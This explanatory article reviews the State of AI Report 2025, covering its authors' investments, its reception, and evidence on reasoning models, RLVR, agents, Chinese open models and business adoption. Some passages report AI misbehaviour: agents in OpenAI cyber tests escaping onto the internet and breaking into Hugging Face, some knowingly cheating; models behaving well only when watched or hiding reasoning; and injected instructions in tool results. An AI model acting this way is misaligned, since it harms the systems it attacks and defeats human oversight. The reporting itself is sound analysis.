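# State of AI Report 2025: its claims, its predictions and how they held up

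## Who made the report, how, and how it was received

The State of AI Report is an annual slide deck about artificial intelligence, free to read online. Nathan Benaich produces it with a small team at his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, which invests in young AI companies. The eighth edition came out on 9 October 2025 and has about 300 slides. They cover twelve months of AI research, business, politics and safety, then present a survey of people who use AI and ten predictions for the year ahead.

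The slides draw on evidence of very uneven strength, such as controlled tests, a payment company's customer records, and announcements of things nobody has built yet. How far to trust a claim depends on the kind of evidence behind it and on who selected it.

### History and team

Benaich started the series in 2018 with Ian Hogarth, who had co-founded the concert service Songkick and then become an angel investor, putting his own money into start-ups. Benaich told the AI search company Zeta Alpha in an interview that the idea grew out of meetings between the two. Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2020), the third edition, had 177 slides, and Hogarth held stakes in more than 60 start-ups, according to his biography in it. So both authors had money in the field from early on. The first editions had a section on talent but none on safety, which got its own section in 2022, according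 to Air Street Capital.

Hogarth's last edition was in 2022. Benaich describes himself as sole author since 2023 on the reference page *State of AI Report*, although the 2024 deck, also titled *State of AI Report*, names Alex Chalmers too, then a colleague at Air Street.

Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) opens with biographies of the three people who worked on it with him. Zeke Gillman was a technology policy fellow at Stanford who had worked in the antitrust division of the US Justice Department. Nell Norman was a graduate student in computing at Imperial College London, studying how language models could help fraudsters run phone scams at scale. Ryan Tovcimak had founded a tracker of the AI industry and had tested leading models for weak points by attacking them.

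Air Street Press (2025), the firm's publishing arm, also thanked seventeen reviewers by name in its launch essay. Three of them had also reviewed the 2024 edition. Some worked at AI labs, including Paige Bailey, whom Air Street Press' *Sitemap* (2025) lists as a conference speaker from Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who does interpretability research there. Reviewers from the labs are well placed to catch technical mistakes, but they are also reviewing slides that rank their employer's models against a rival's.

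### How the team compiles it

Benaich calls the deck a "curated compilation of the most significant and thought-provoking work" of the year. The team follows papers, company announcements and market data, picks out what seems important, and turns it into slides with charts and short commentary. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside sources. The spending figures come from Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bills, and the model download counts come from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The team ran the survey and made the predictions itself.

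The report is a small operation. For the 2026 edition, Benaich advertised for one remote research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for up to $3,000. The assistant would follow the research, build charts and slides, check facts and coordinate the peer review.

Benaich's team chooses what to include afresh each October, and a second team given the same twelve months and the same brief would produce a different deck. In a systematic review, by contrast, researchers fix their search terms and their rules for including a study beforehand, so that another team could repeat the search and get the same list. The deck also has no fixed set of indicators. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, comes closer to having one, since its editors make tracking over time central to their mission.

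A reader can learn from the deck that a result exists and where to find it, but not how typical it is. Several slides in a row on the failures of a certain kind of model might reflect a consensus among researchers or only what an editor found interesting.

### The terms that recur

Much of the 2025 edition concerns *reasoning models*. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it check its work or try another approach. The first to attract wide attention was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. That year, Benaich and Chalmers repeated OpenAI's own figures, in which o1 scored about 84 on a hard American school mathematics competition and the company's earlier GPT-4o scored 13. o1 cost three to four times as much as GPT-4o for the same amount of text.

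An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using a website, to complete a task. Benaich defines it together with its environment, the world it acts in. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and often a reward (a signal that the action was good or bad), and the agent acts again. Developers can use the record of these exchanges for further training. A long task has many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result.

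Training a model sets a very large number of internal values, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model is available only through its owner's service. An open-weight model may still have closed training data or a restrictive licence, and Benaich and Chalmers noted in 2024 that people use the label "open source" for vastly different practices.

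Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for good results. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program decides the reward by comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps behind the successful ones more likely. In the web version of *State of AI Report 2025*, which Air Street published later, Benaich points out that automatic checking does not necessarily extend to open-ended judgments, where people may disagree about what a correct or useful answer is.

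### The six parts

The first section, on research, covers reasoning models and agents and their use in olympiad mathematics, laboratory science, protein design and robotics. The industry section covers revenue, business customers and data centres, especially Stargate, a project to spend $500 billion over four years on 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States.

The safety section covers cyberattacks, funding, and experiments on whether models hide unwanted behaviour. Eleven large US safety organisations were expected to spend a combined $133 million in 2025. Air Street Press said this was less than the leading labs spend in a day, which would mean the labs together spend nearly $49 billion a year. The report ends with the survey, which had about 1,200 respondents, followed by ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades for the previous ten.

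The main theme of the politics section, which follows industry, is that governments had begun to treat AI as industrial capacity. The United States promoted the export of a full "AI stack" to its allies, with chips, models, software, applications and technical standards sold as one package. A country that buys the package may host data centres but still depend on foreign suppliers for everything else. Other governments backed "sovereign AI", meaning models or computing power under national control, in projects from South Korea to Saudi Arabia. The team warned of "sovereignty washing", where a project without local expertise deepens the dependence it was supposed to end. On Europe, Air Street Press wrote that only three member states were compliant with the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, and that pressure for a pause was mounting. Later events supported the warning about dependence.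 Benaich recounts in *State of AI Report 2026* (2026) that a US export directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company suspended both for all users until it announced restored access on 1 July. He put the pledges of selected sovereign AI programmes at about $138 billion by then, with some still in procurement.

### The author's investments

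Air Street makes money from the industry the report covers. The firm makes investments of $500,000 to $10 million in what it calls AI-first companies, and its page on the report, titled *State of AI Report*, has carried a banner for a new $232 million fund.

Some of these companies appear in the report. One is Profluent, which uses language models to design proteins. The launch essay says that Profluent's ProGen3 model "created a compute frontier for protein language models" and opened a path to new therapies, but it doesn't mention that Air Street is an investor. Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* lists Profluent's $106 million financing among the firm's follow-on investments that year.

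Benaich's personal holdings are also relevant. One is Synthesia, a British maker of AI video avatars. In its summary of the deck, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that Synthesia had passed $100 million in revenue and had 70% of the Fortune 100 as customers, though Air Street's own year-end review gives the customer share as "over 60%". Another holding is Crusoe, which builds data centres for Stargate, a project the launch essay greeted with "What a time to be alive."

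In the 2024 deck, Benaich and Chalmers declared interests as "investors and/or advisors, personally or via funds" in companies whose work they cited, and linked to Air Street's portfolio. The notice was on slide 208, after the thanks and the list of reviewers. The Batch, a newsletter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote of the 2025 edition in *The Year AI Went Industrial* that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest". With a general notice like this, readers have to work out for themselves which slides concern a company in which the author has a stake.

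Air Street also describes the series as independent. Air Street Capital's *About the State of AI* contrasts it with "vendor-sponsored reports", and according to the reference page, no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. This is a narrow claim to independence, because a slide's author can gain when the company on it does well even if nobody paid for the slide.

Most of the report's figures come from other sources, and readers can check them. The choice of material and the tone are harder to check, and an investor in AI benefits from general optimism even on slides that don't mention his companies. Still, the report includes much that a mere promoter would have left out, such as a passage on the "exotic financial structures" that big technology companies use to raise money and that hide the sector's debts. Benaich has since become more open about his stakes. In the 2026 launch essay, he calls Profluent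 "my portfolio company" and names four more of his investments when he discusses robotics.

### Reception

Air Street, the report's publisher, calls it "the most widely read and trusted" publication of its kind in the deck, in the launch essay and on the website. The year-end review reports over half a million views in a year, but that figure covers everything on Air Street Press. The About page lists mentions in The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg, MIT Technology Review and Fortune. The list is evidence that journalists use the series, but it has no dates, so it is little evidence of what they thought of the 2025 edition.

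Specialist outlets mostly summarised the deck. The Batch was the most favourable, praising its "detailed context and evidence", its links between scattered developments, and its consistent perspective from year to year. It found most of the new predictions unsurprising. In its reading, the deck's main message was that the obstacles to AI's economic promise had moved from technical limits to capital, politics and physics.

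Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), written for people in European research policy, gave a more mixed account of the same slides. It reported that the EU had overtaken China in private AI investment, with $8 billion so far that year against $5 billion, but that the United States had $109 billion and 17 times the EU's supercomputing capacity. Chinese open models had surpassed those of the French lab Mistral. Science|Business called the report "generally bullish" on business adoption, but added that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money and that the American investment boom was widely seen as a bubble.

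The deck contains support for both optimism and caution about AI, and Gilbert + Tobin gave more space to the doubts. Its summary lists the less flattering findings under the heading "The overhyped?": new reasoning models often improved on old ones by less than the margin of error, an irrelevant remark about cats could double their error rate, and systems that combine several agents reached a performance limit on complex problems.

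The blogger Philipp Dubach (2025), in a post also titled *The State of AI Report 2025*, wrote that a report by an investor in AI-first companies "obviously comes with a lot of bias". He also objected to the survey's self-selected sample, but found the review of the year's research useful. Air Street Press wrote at the end of 2025 that people had "debated, critiqued, and pressure-tested" the report in public and private, but it named no critics and answered no specific objections.

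The publisher later added some of the missing caveats. The launch essay cites Ramp's data as showing that 44% of US businesses pay for AI, and presents Stargate as a "$500B, 10GW US mega-cluster". In the later web version, the caption over the Ramp chart refers to adoption "in Ramp's customer base", and the one for data centres reads "Announced capacity is not operating capacity". Benaich adds there that the survey describes engaged practitioners, not the general population, and that the fast growth of AI companies does not establish what would happen if any given company adopted AI. But the reference page, last updated in July 2026, still gives the Ramp figure as 44% of US businesses.

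## Reasoning models, agents and safety: what the tests show

The 2025 edition's main research claim is that reasoning defined the year. In Benaich's summary, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek traded the lead and brought reasoning models into real products. OpenAI stayed narrowly ahead, with Chinese models a few points behind. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view that December. He called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

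### Training on answers a program can check

RLVR usually starts with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no training of this kind, and a set of problems with known answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight or sixteen. A program checks the final answers and gives each right one a 1 and each wrong one a 0. The most common version then compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

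No one grades the intermediate steps. Karpathy argued that models develop them anyway, breaking a problem into smaller calculations because attempts that do so succeed more often. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits mathematics and programming because a program can check answers millions of times without human markers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as "fundamentally constrained" to such tasks. Developers have tried to get around this limit with rubrics, which are small sets of rules for grading answers that have no single correct form. The deck lists rubrics among the year's new directions.

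The best evidence for reasoning models came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Harmonic reached gold-medal scores, as *The Year AI Went Industrial* noted. The contest has only six problems, but they are new each year, so a model can't have memorised the solutions, and they require full proofs, so guessing the final answer earns little. Air Street Press also pointed to open systems that write formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line.

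AI has since moved beyond contest problems to open research problems. In the 2026 edition, Benaich counted nine solutions in a collection of such problems kept by the research group Epoch AI. AI systems found four on their own and five with people. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

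### Scores within the margin of error

According to a slide in the same deck on "the illusion of reasoning gains", improvements from recent methods "fall entirely within baseline model variance ranges", so progress in reasoning may be illusory. Much of this is due to the size of the tests.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, was a popular test in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 exam had 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points to a model's score. The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, this is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/30, or about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about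 32 to 68. If one model scores 50 and another 60, they differ by three questions, which is weak evidence that the second is better.

The slide's source is *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices a model makes while writing. The standard deviation of scores on the small tests was between 5 and 15 points. Moving a model to different hardware could shift its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which reduces the effect of chance in any single run, but the test still has only 30 questions. Scores also depend on the year of the exam. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a small reasoning model from Microsoft, compared results on AIME exams going back to 1983 and found that most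 models did substantially worse on those of 1994 and 2025.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under equal conditions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning. In the retest, one Open-RS model scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for the model it was trained from. Most other models trained from the same base did no better, but DeepScaleR reached 37.0 and improved across several tests.

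These were small models that had already learned from the written reasoning of a much larger one, so there may have been little left to gain. Reinforcement learning produced real improvements in the retest when it started from a base model. One method raised the score of a base model with 7 billion parameters from 64.3 to 79.4 on a set of 500 problems, on which scores hardly varied between runs. But the gains from reinforcement learning on base models were mostly smaller than those from ordinary training on worked examples.

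The slide's claim is therefore too broad. The retest shows that many academic papers reported noise as progress on small open-weight models. It did not cover the leading labs' models, and noise can't explain a jump as large as the one OpenAI reported between GPT-4o and o1 in 2024.

By late 2026, the difficulty is in comparing models that score near the maximum. Benaich writes that models now approach the maximum within months on benchmarks meant to last for years. On a 30-question test, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the closest competing model may differ by only one question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that labs disclose less than they used to, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

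### The sentence about cats

According to another slide, now one of the most repeated parts of the deck, adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a maths problem doubles the chance that a leading reasoning model gets it wrong. The claim matches the original paper's abstract but not its table of results.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used one language model to search for distracting sentences that made another fail. They kept three and added them to 225 problems: the remark about cats, advice to save 20% of one's earnings, and a misleading question, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They ran each problem six times with and without the additions. The cat sentence left the error rate of DeepSeek's R1 unchanged (a factor of 1.0) but multiplied that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24. The misleading question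 doubled R1's errors.

The paper's headline figure is a threefold increase in failures, where a problem is counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. R1's failure rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. This is a weakness, and the added sentences also made some answers much longer and so more expensive, but R1 still solved the great majority of the problems. In a more serious example from the deck, Apple researchers found that adding a single clause that only looked relevant could cut performance by 65%.

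### Whether RLVR adds ability

In his slide on RLVR, Benaich calls it promising but writes that "the evidence cuts both ways", and cites two studies that disagree. According to one, the training only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while according to the other, it improves the reasoning itself.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with their base models. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The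 base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good solutions easier to sample but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

A model given hundreds of tries will sometimes reach the right answer by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the answer and the steps leading to it are correct. Under this stricter rule, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

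They also argued mathematically that training with a checker that looks only at answers should still improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and a fifth of the attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. Sound attempts average 0.9, which is above the overall average, and faulty ones average 0.3, which is below it, so training favours the sound ones on average. The argument depends on sound reasoning having the better success rate and on the model getting at least some attempts right.

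Neither study is decisive. Wen and colleagues had to rely on a small language model to mark the steps, and checked only some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing objection and checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On one benchmark, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, but on AIME they could judge only six problems. Their programming results are harder to dismiss, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

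Research in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard training can hardly improve pass@k at high k. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, since the chance of failing every time is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't raise the score for 256 attempts, but it makes the model's solutions more alike, and the model then becomes unable to solve some other problems.

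In their experiment, training a small model for 20 rounds instead of 5 raised its score for one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut its score for 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no observed successes, the score for 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Yue and colleagues correctly measured a fall in the total number of problems solved, but such a fall doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

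*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty to problems that a model never solves, since they give standard training no successful attempt to reinforce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, suggests that studies often conflict because some base models already suit the task and others don't. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supported the sceptics on one point, finding that in arithmetic the training changed what models wrote but not how they represented errors internally.

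The dispute is partly about degree. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so in a strict sense the base model "contains" every solution. But a solution that appears once in a million attempts is practically unavailable to someone who asks once, so training that makes it appear in half of attempts adds something useful. The AI proofs of 2026 can't settle the question, because the experiments used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters and nobody has published the same comparison for the models behind those proofs.

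### Agents, their tools and the laboratory

According to the 2025 deck, agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard have improved "by leaps and bounds" but still fall short. Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of failure grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, completes a 50-step task only 36% of the time. Small gains in reliability, or an ability to notice and undo errors, therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

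The deck's verdict soon became outdated. In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of the improvement comes from the software around the model. Benaich's 2026 edition cites a controlled study in which better tools, context and feedback raised the open-weight model GLM-5.1's score on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to its weights. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But an agent's score clearly depends on the whole set-up, so comparing two models is fair only if they get the same tools.

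Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced and Air Street Press called "the new USB-C of AI". Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services may take 200 separate connectors without a common standard, but only 30 adapters with one, because each application and each service needs just one adapter. By October 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the code editor VS Code all supported the protocol.

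The same convenience creates a risk, because an agent reads what a connected service sends back, and a malicious or hacked service can include instructions that the agent may follow. If the agent has access to someone's email or files, an attacker can try to reach them through the agent. Benaich argues that every added connection changes a system's security assumptions as well as its functions.

The deck also presents AI as a "lab partner". Its main example is Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which several agents propose hypotheses, criticise each other's ideas and rank those that remain. Researchers tested some of its candidate leukaemia drugs in cell cultures. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the hypothesis. But cell cultures are the earliest stage of testing, and many substances that kill cancer cells in a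 dish turn out to be useless or toxic in patients. People also ran the experiments, so this was not the start-to-finish discovery by agents that the deck predicted for the following year.

Benaich was cautious about the wider field because models that predict how drug molecules bind can do well on familiar chemistry but struggle with new compounds. In 2026 he reported that phase 3 trials, usually the last stage before approval, were recruiting patients for two medicines from companies built around AI drug discovery, one for severe asthma and one for a lung disease. The results will be stronger evidence about AI in medicine than anything in the 2025 deck.

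### Safety budgets and institutes

Air Street Press compares the US safety organisations' $133 million with what the leading labs "burn in a day", which implies that the labs burn about $48.5 billion a year. If "burn" means money lost, as it usually does for start-ups, that figure looks too high. *The Year AI Went Industrial* puts the combined revenue of 16 AI companies at nearly $18.5 billion a year in August 2025, and a loss of $48.5 billion would be more than two and a half times that.

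If "burn" covers all spending, including data centres built by Google and other large companies, the comparison holds easily. Four US cloud companies planned to invest about $733 billion in 2026, or $2 billion a day, although much of that capacity serves ordinary customers. The $133 million also excludes the labs' own safety teams. So the comparison shows how small the outside organisations are next to the companies they study, but not what share of AI spending goes to safety.

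Benaich's summary of the safety section also reports that some labs missed deadlines they had set themselves or quietly abandoned testing protocols. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, added safeguards in case their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. All of these commitments were voluntary, so a company could drop one without breaking any law.

Governments had set up their own testing bodies, and Air Street Press said this network had "collapsed" after the US stopped attending its meetings. It also said the US and UK had rebranded "safety" into "security". That is true of the UK, whose AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, but the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new name is also weak evidence that the work changed. The British institute kept testing models and later published two years of results in its *Frontier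 AI Trends Report*.

The deck's safety slides also describe experiments in which models behaved well only when supervised or hid their real reasoning. Benaich raised the same concern about newer models in 2026.

### The cyber estimate and real incidents

The safety section includes an estimate that AI's offensive cyber abilities double every five months. *The Year AI Went Industrial* attributed it only to "one analysis". Estimates of this type usually rest on a *time horizon*. Researchers time human experts on a set of hacking tasks, then run successive models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Plotting time horizons against the models' release dates gives a doubling time.

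A time horizon is useful for following a trend, but it depends on the choice of tasks and on a few models at each end of the trend line. It also doesn't measure what defenders can do with the same models. Small differences in the doubling time compound quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found performance doubling every eight months in some of the areas it tests. At that rate, performance would increase eightfold over two years, compared with 28-fold if it doubled every five months.

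By 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber tests, which were run with reduced safeguards, had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Benaich's account of OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 machines, gained access to credentials and downloaded four private repositories. METR and Redwood, two organisations that study AI risk, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible. Some went ahead even though they recognised that cheating in this way was unethical.

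A time horizon would not have predicted this, because it measures how hard a task an agent can complete, and the trouble began with tasks that no agent could complete. Hugging Face then had difficulty investigating because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained the attackers' code. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to find out what the American agents had done.

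## Chinese open models, AI spending and the user survey: what the counts show

Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, as other developers had already been doing. Benaich reported in the 2025 deck that developers were increasingly building on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen accounted for more than 40% of new monthly derivative models on Hugging Face, which are models made by further training or adapting a published open-weight model. The share built on Meta's Llama had fallen from about 50% in late 2024 to 15%.

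Benaich gave several reasons. Chinese models had become much better, and they came in many sizes, so developers could choose one to suit their hardware. Their licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use, change and redistribute them with few conditions. Chinese labs also led in the free software that researchers use for reinforcement learning. Meta had built Llama 4 as a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Small teams find such models harder to adapt than conventional ones.

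The licences had loosened only recently. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that Alibaba limited two versions of Qwen 2.5 to research use in 2024 but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 the next year. By November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee had found that some new Chinese licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. To explain the quality of the models, the committees also cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities.

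### Derivatives and downloads

Hugging Face records a derivative's parent in a tag on its page. Lambert and Brand (2026) used these tags in *The ATOM Report* to follow about 1,500 language models. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out copies that people had merely converted to run on their own computers. By February 2026, Qwen's share of new derivatives had reached 69%. Llama's had peaked at 44% in August 2024, a little below Benaich's figure, and then fallen to 11%. The trend in the deck was therefore real and continued after publication. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 were based on Chinese models, but they took that figure from the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

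A derivative is evidence that somebody adapted a model, but it may have no regular users, and one person can upload hundreds. Lambert and Brand attributed a spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter. The total is also uncertain, since Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in a summer 2026 report that Constellation Research quoted, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that summer.

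Downloads are a broader measure, but automated programs make many of them. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a test program that fetches the same model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year. A company that fetches the model once adds one download, even if it uses the model to serve a million customers.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove the automatic traffic. Using Hugging Face's internal records, they counted at most one download per user per day, and only for models less than a year old. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of these downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Individuals with no listed affiliation had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Many uploaders in these last two categories repackage models from large companies, and downloads of a repackaged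 Qwen model count for whoever uploaded it. Longpre and colleagues consider it equally valid to credit the original developer, which can change the national shares a great deal.

Other counts give China a much bigger lead. A table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, an article about the same study, puts China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. It gives China 2.7 billion downloads, but the study's entire cleaned dataset contains only 2.2 billion, so the table must use a looser count. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the previous year. China leads in all these counts, but the margin could be about one percentage point or more than 16.

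Small models account for most downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs together, according to Lambert and Brand. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion had 1%, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service. Models have also become hard to assign to countries. According to the same summary, most open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the United States in early 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones.

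Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads in six months is the least comparable of the download counts. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) set it against Hugging Face's counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand had counted 153.6 million downloads for Qwen in February, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Alibaba's total seems to be the company's own and may cover other websites or follow other counting rules, so dividing it by Google's gives a meaningless ratio.

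### How good the models are, and who uses them

In the deck, Benaich distinguished models' popularity with developers from their quality. He wrote that the most intelligent models "remain closed", and the five he named all came from American companies. Among open-weight models, he put OpenAI's gpt-oss alongside Qwen.

The open models ranked differently on different tests. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena, where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. They found 22 Chinese releases above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model. But on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gpt-oss-120b scored 59 and GLM-4.6, a joint leader among open models in the Arena, scored 56. Users' votes partly reflect style, and developers can tune a model to win them.

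Closed models were still a few months ahead on average in late 2026, although a Chinese lab had topped a major task leaderboard. On 1 September, closed models held the first four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which estimated that open models were about four months behind. Hugging Face's autumn report put the gap at two to five months, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

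The results behind that average differ widely between tasks. On a software engineering test in the autumn report, China's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable $13.41. Many companies would accept the cheaper model for ordinary programming. But on a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the open models less than 10%.

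The best evidence of use in products comes from the two House committees, which obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months.

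Download counts could not have revealed these serious commercial uses. But the committees chose the three companies, and the committee chairmen wanted Congress to support American alternatives, so the cases don't show what share of US firms depends on Chinese models. The committees also found that much of the use is hard to track.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, offers a partial view of the wider market. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. They had data only on the ten most used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its users and its choice of models are unrepresentative. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of AI usage,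 measured by the amount of text, but 4% of the revenue.

### Businesses that pay for AI

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so this use would not appear in records of payments to AI companies, which are the source of the deck's main figure on business adoption. In Ramp's data, 43.8% of US business customers paid for AI in September 2025, up from 5% in January 2023, according to a summary of the deck by the software company Neodata. The rate was 73% among technology companies and 58% in finance. A business with a single subscription counts the same as one that uses AI in every department.

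The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of US firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In its September 2025 update, Ramp (2025) quoted the survey's latest result as 9%, about a fifth of Ramp's own figure. Ramp argued that the survey misses a lot of AI use, which is possible because the person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues use. But a survey of use can also pick up free tools, which payment records miss, so the difference in method could make the survey's figure higher or lower than Ramp's.

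Much of the gap probably comes from who is counted. Businesses that get their cards from a young financial technology company are probably more open to new software than the average restaurant or building firm. Suppose firms like Ramp's customers make up a tenth of all US businesses and 44% of them pay for AI, while 5% of the others do. The national rate would be 0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.9%. Both measurements could then be accurate, but the launch essay's "44% of US businesses" would be about five times too high.

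Ramp's data are better evidence of growth in AI adoption than of its level, since the company measures its own customers every month. The adoption rate kept rising after the deck came out, to 44.8% in October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Even the trend needs some care, because Ramp's mix of customers may have changed since 2023 and Ramp revises how it identifies AI spending. One revision shrank a decline that the company had reported a month earlier, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025).

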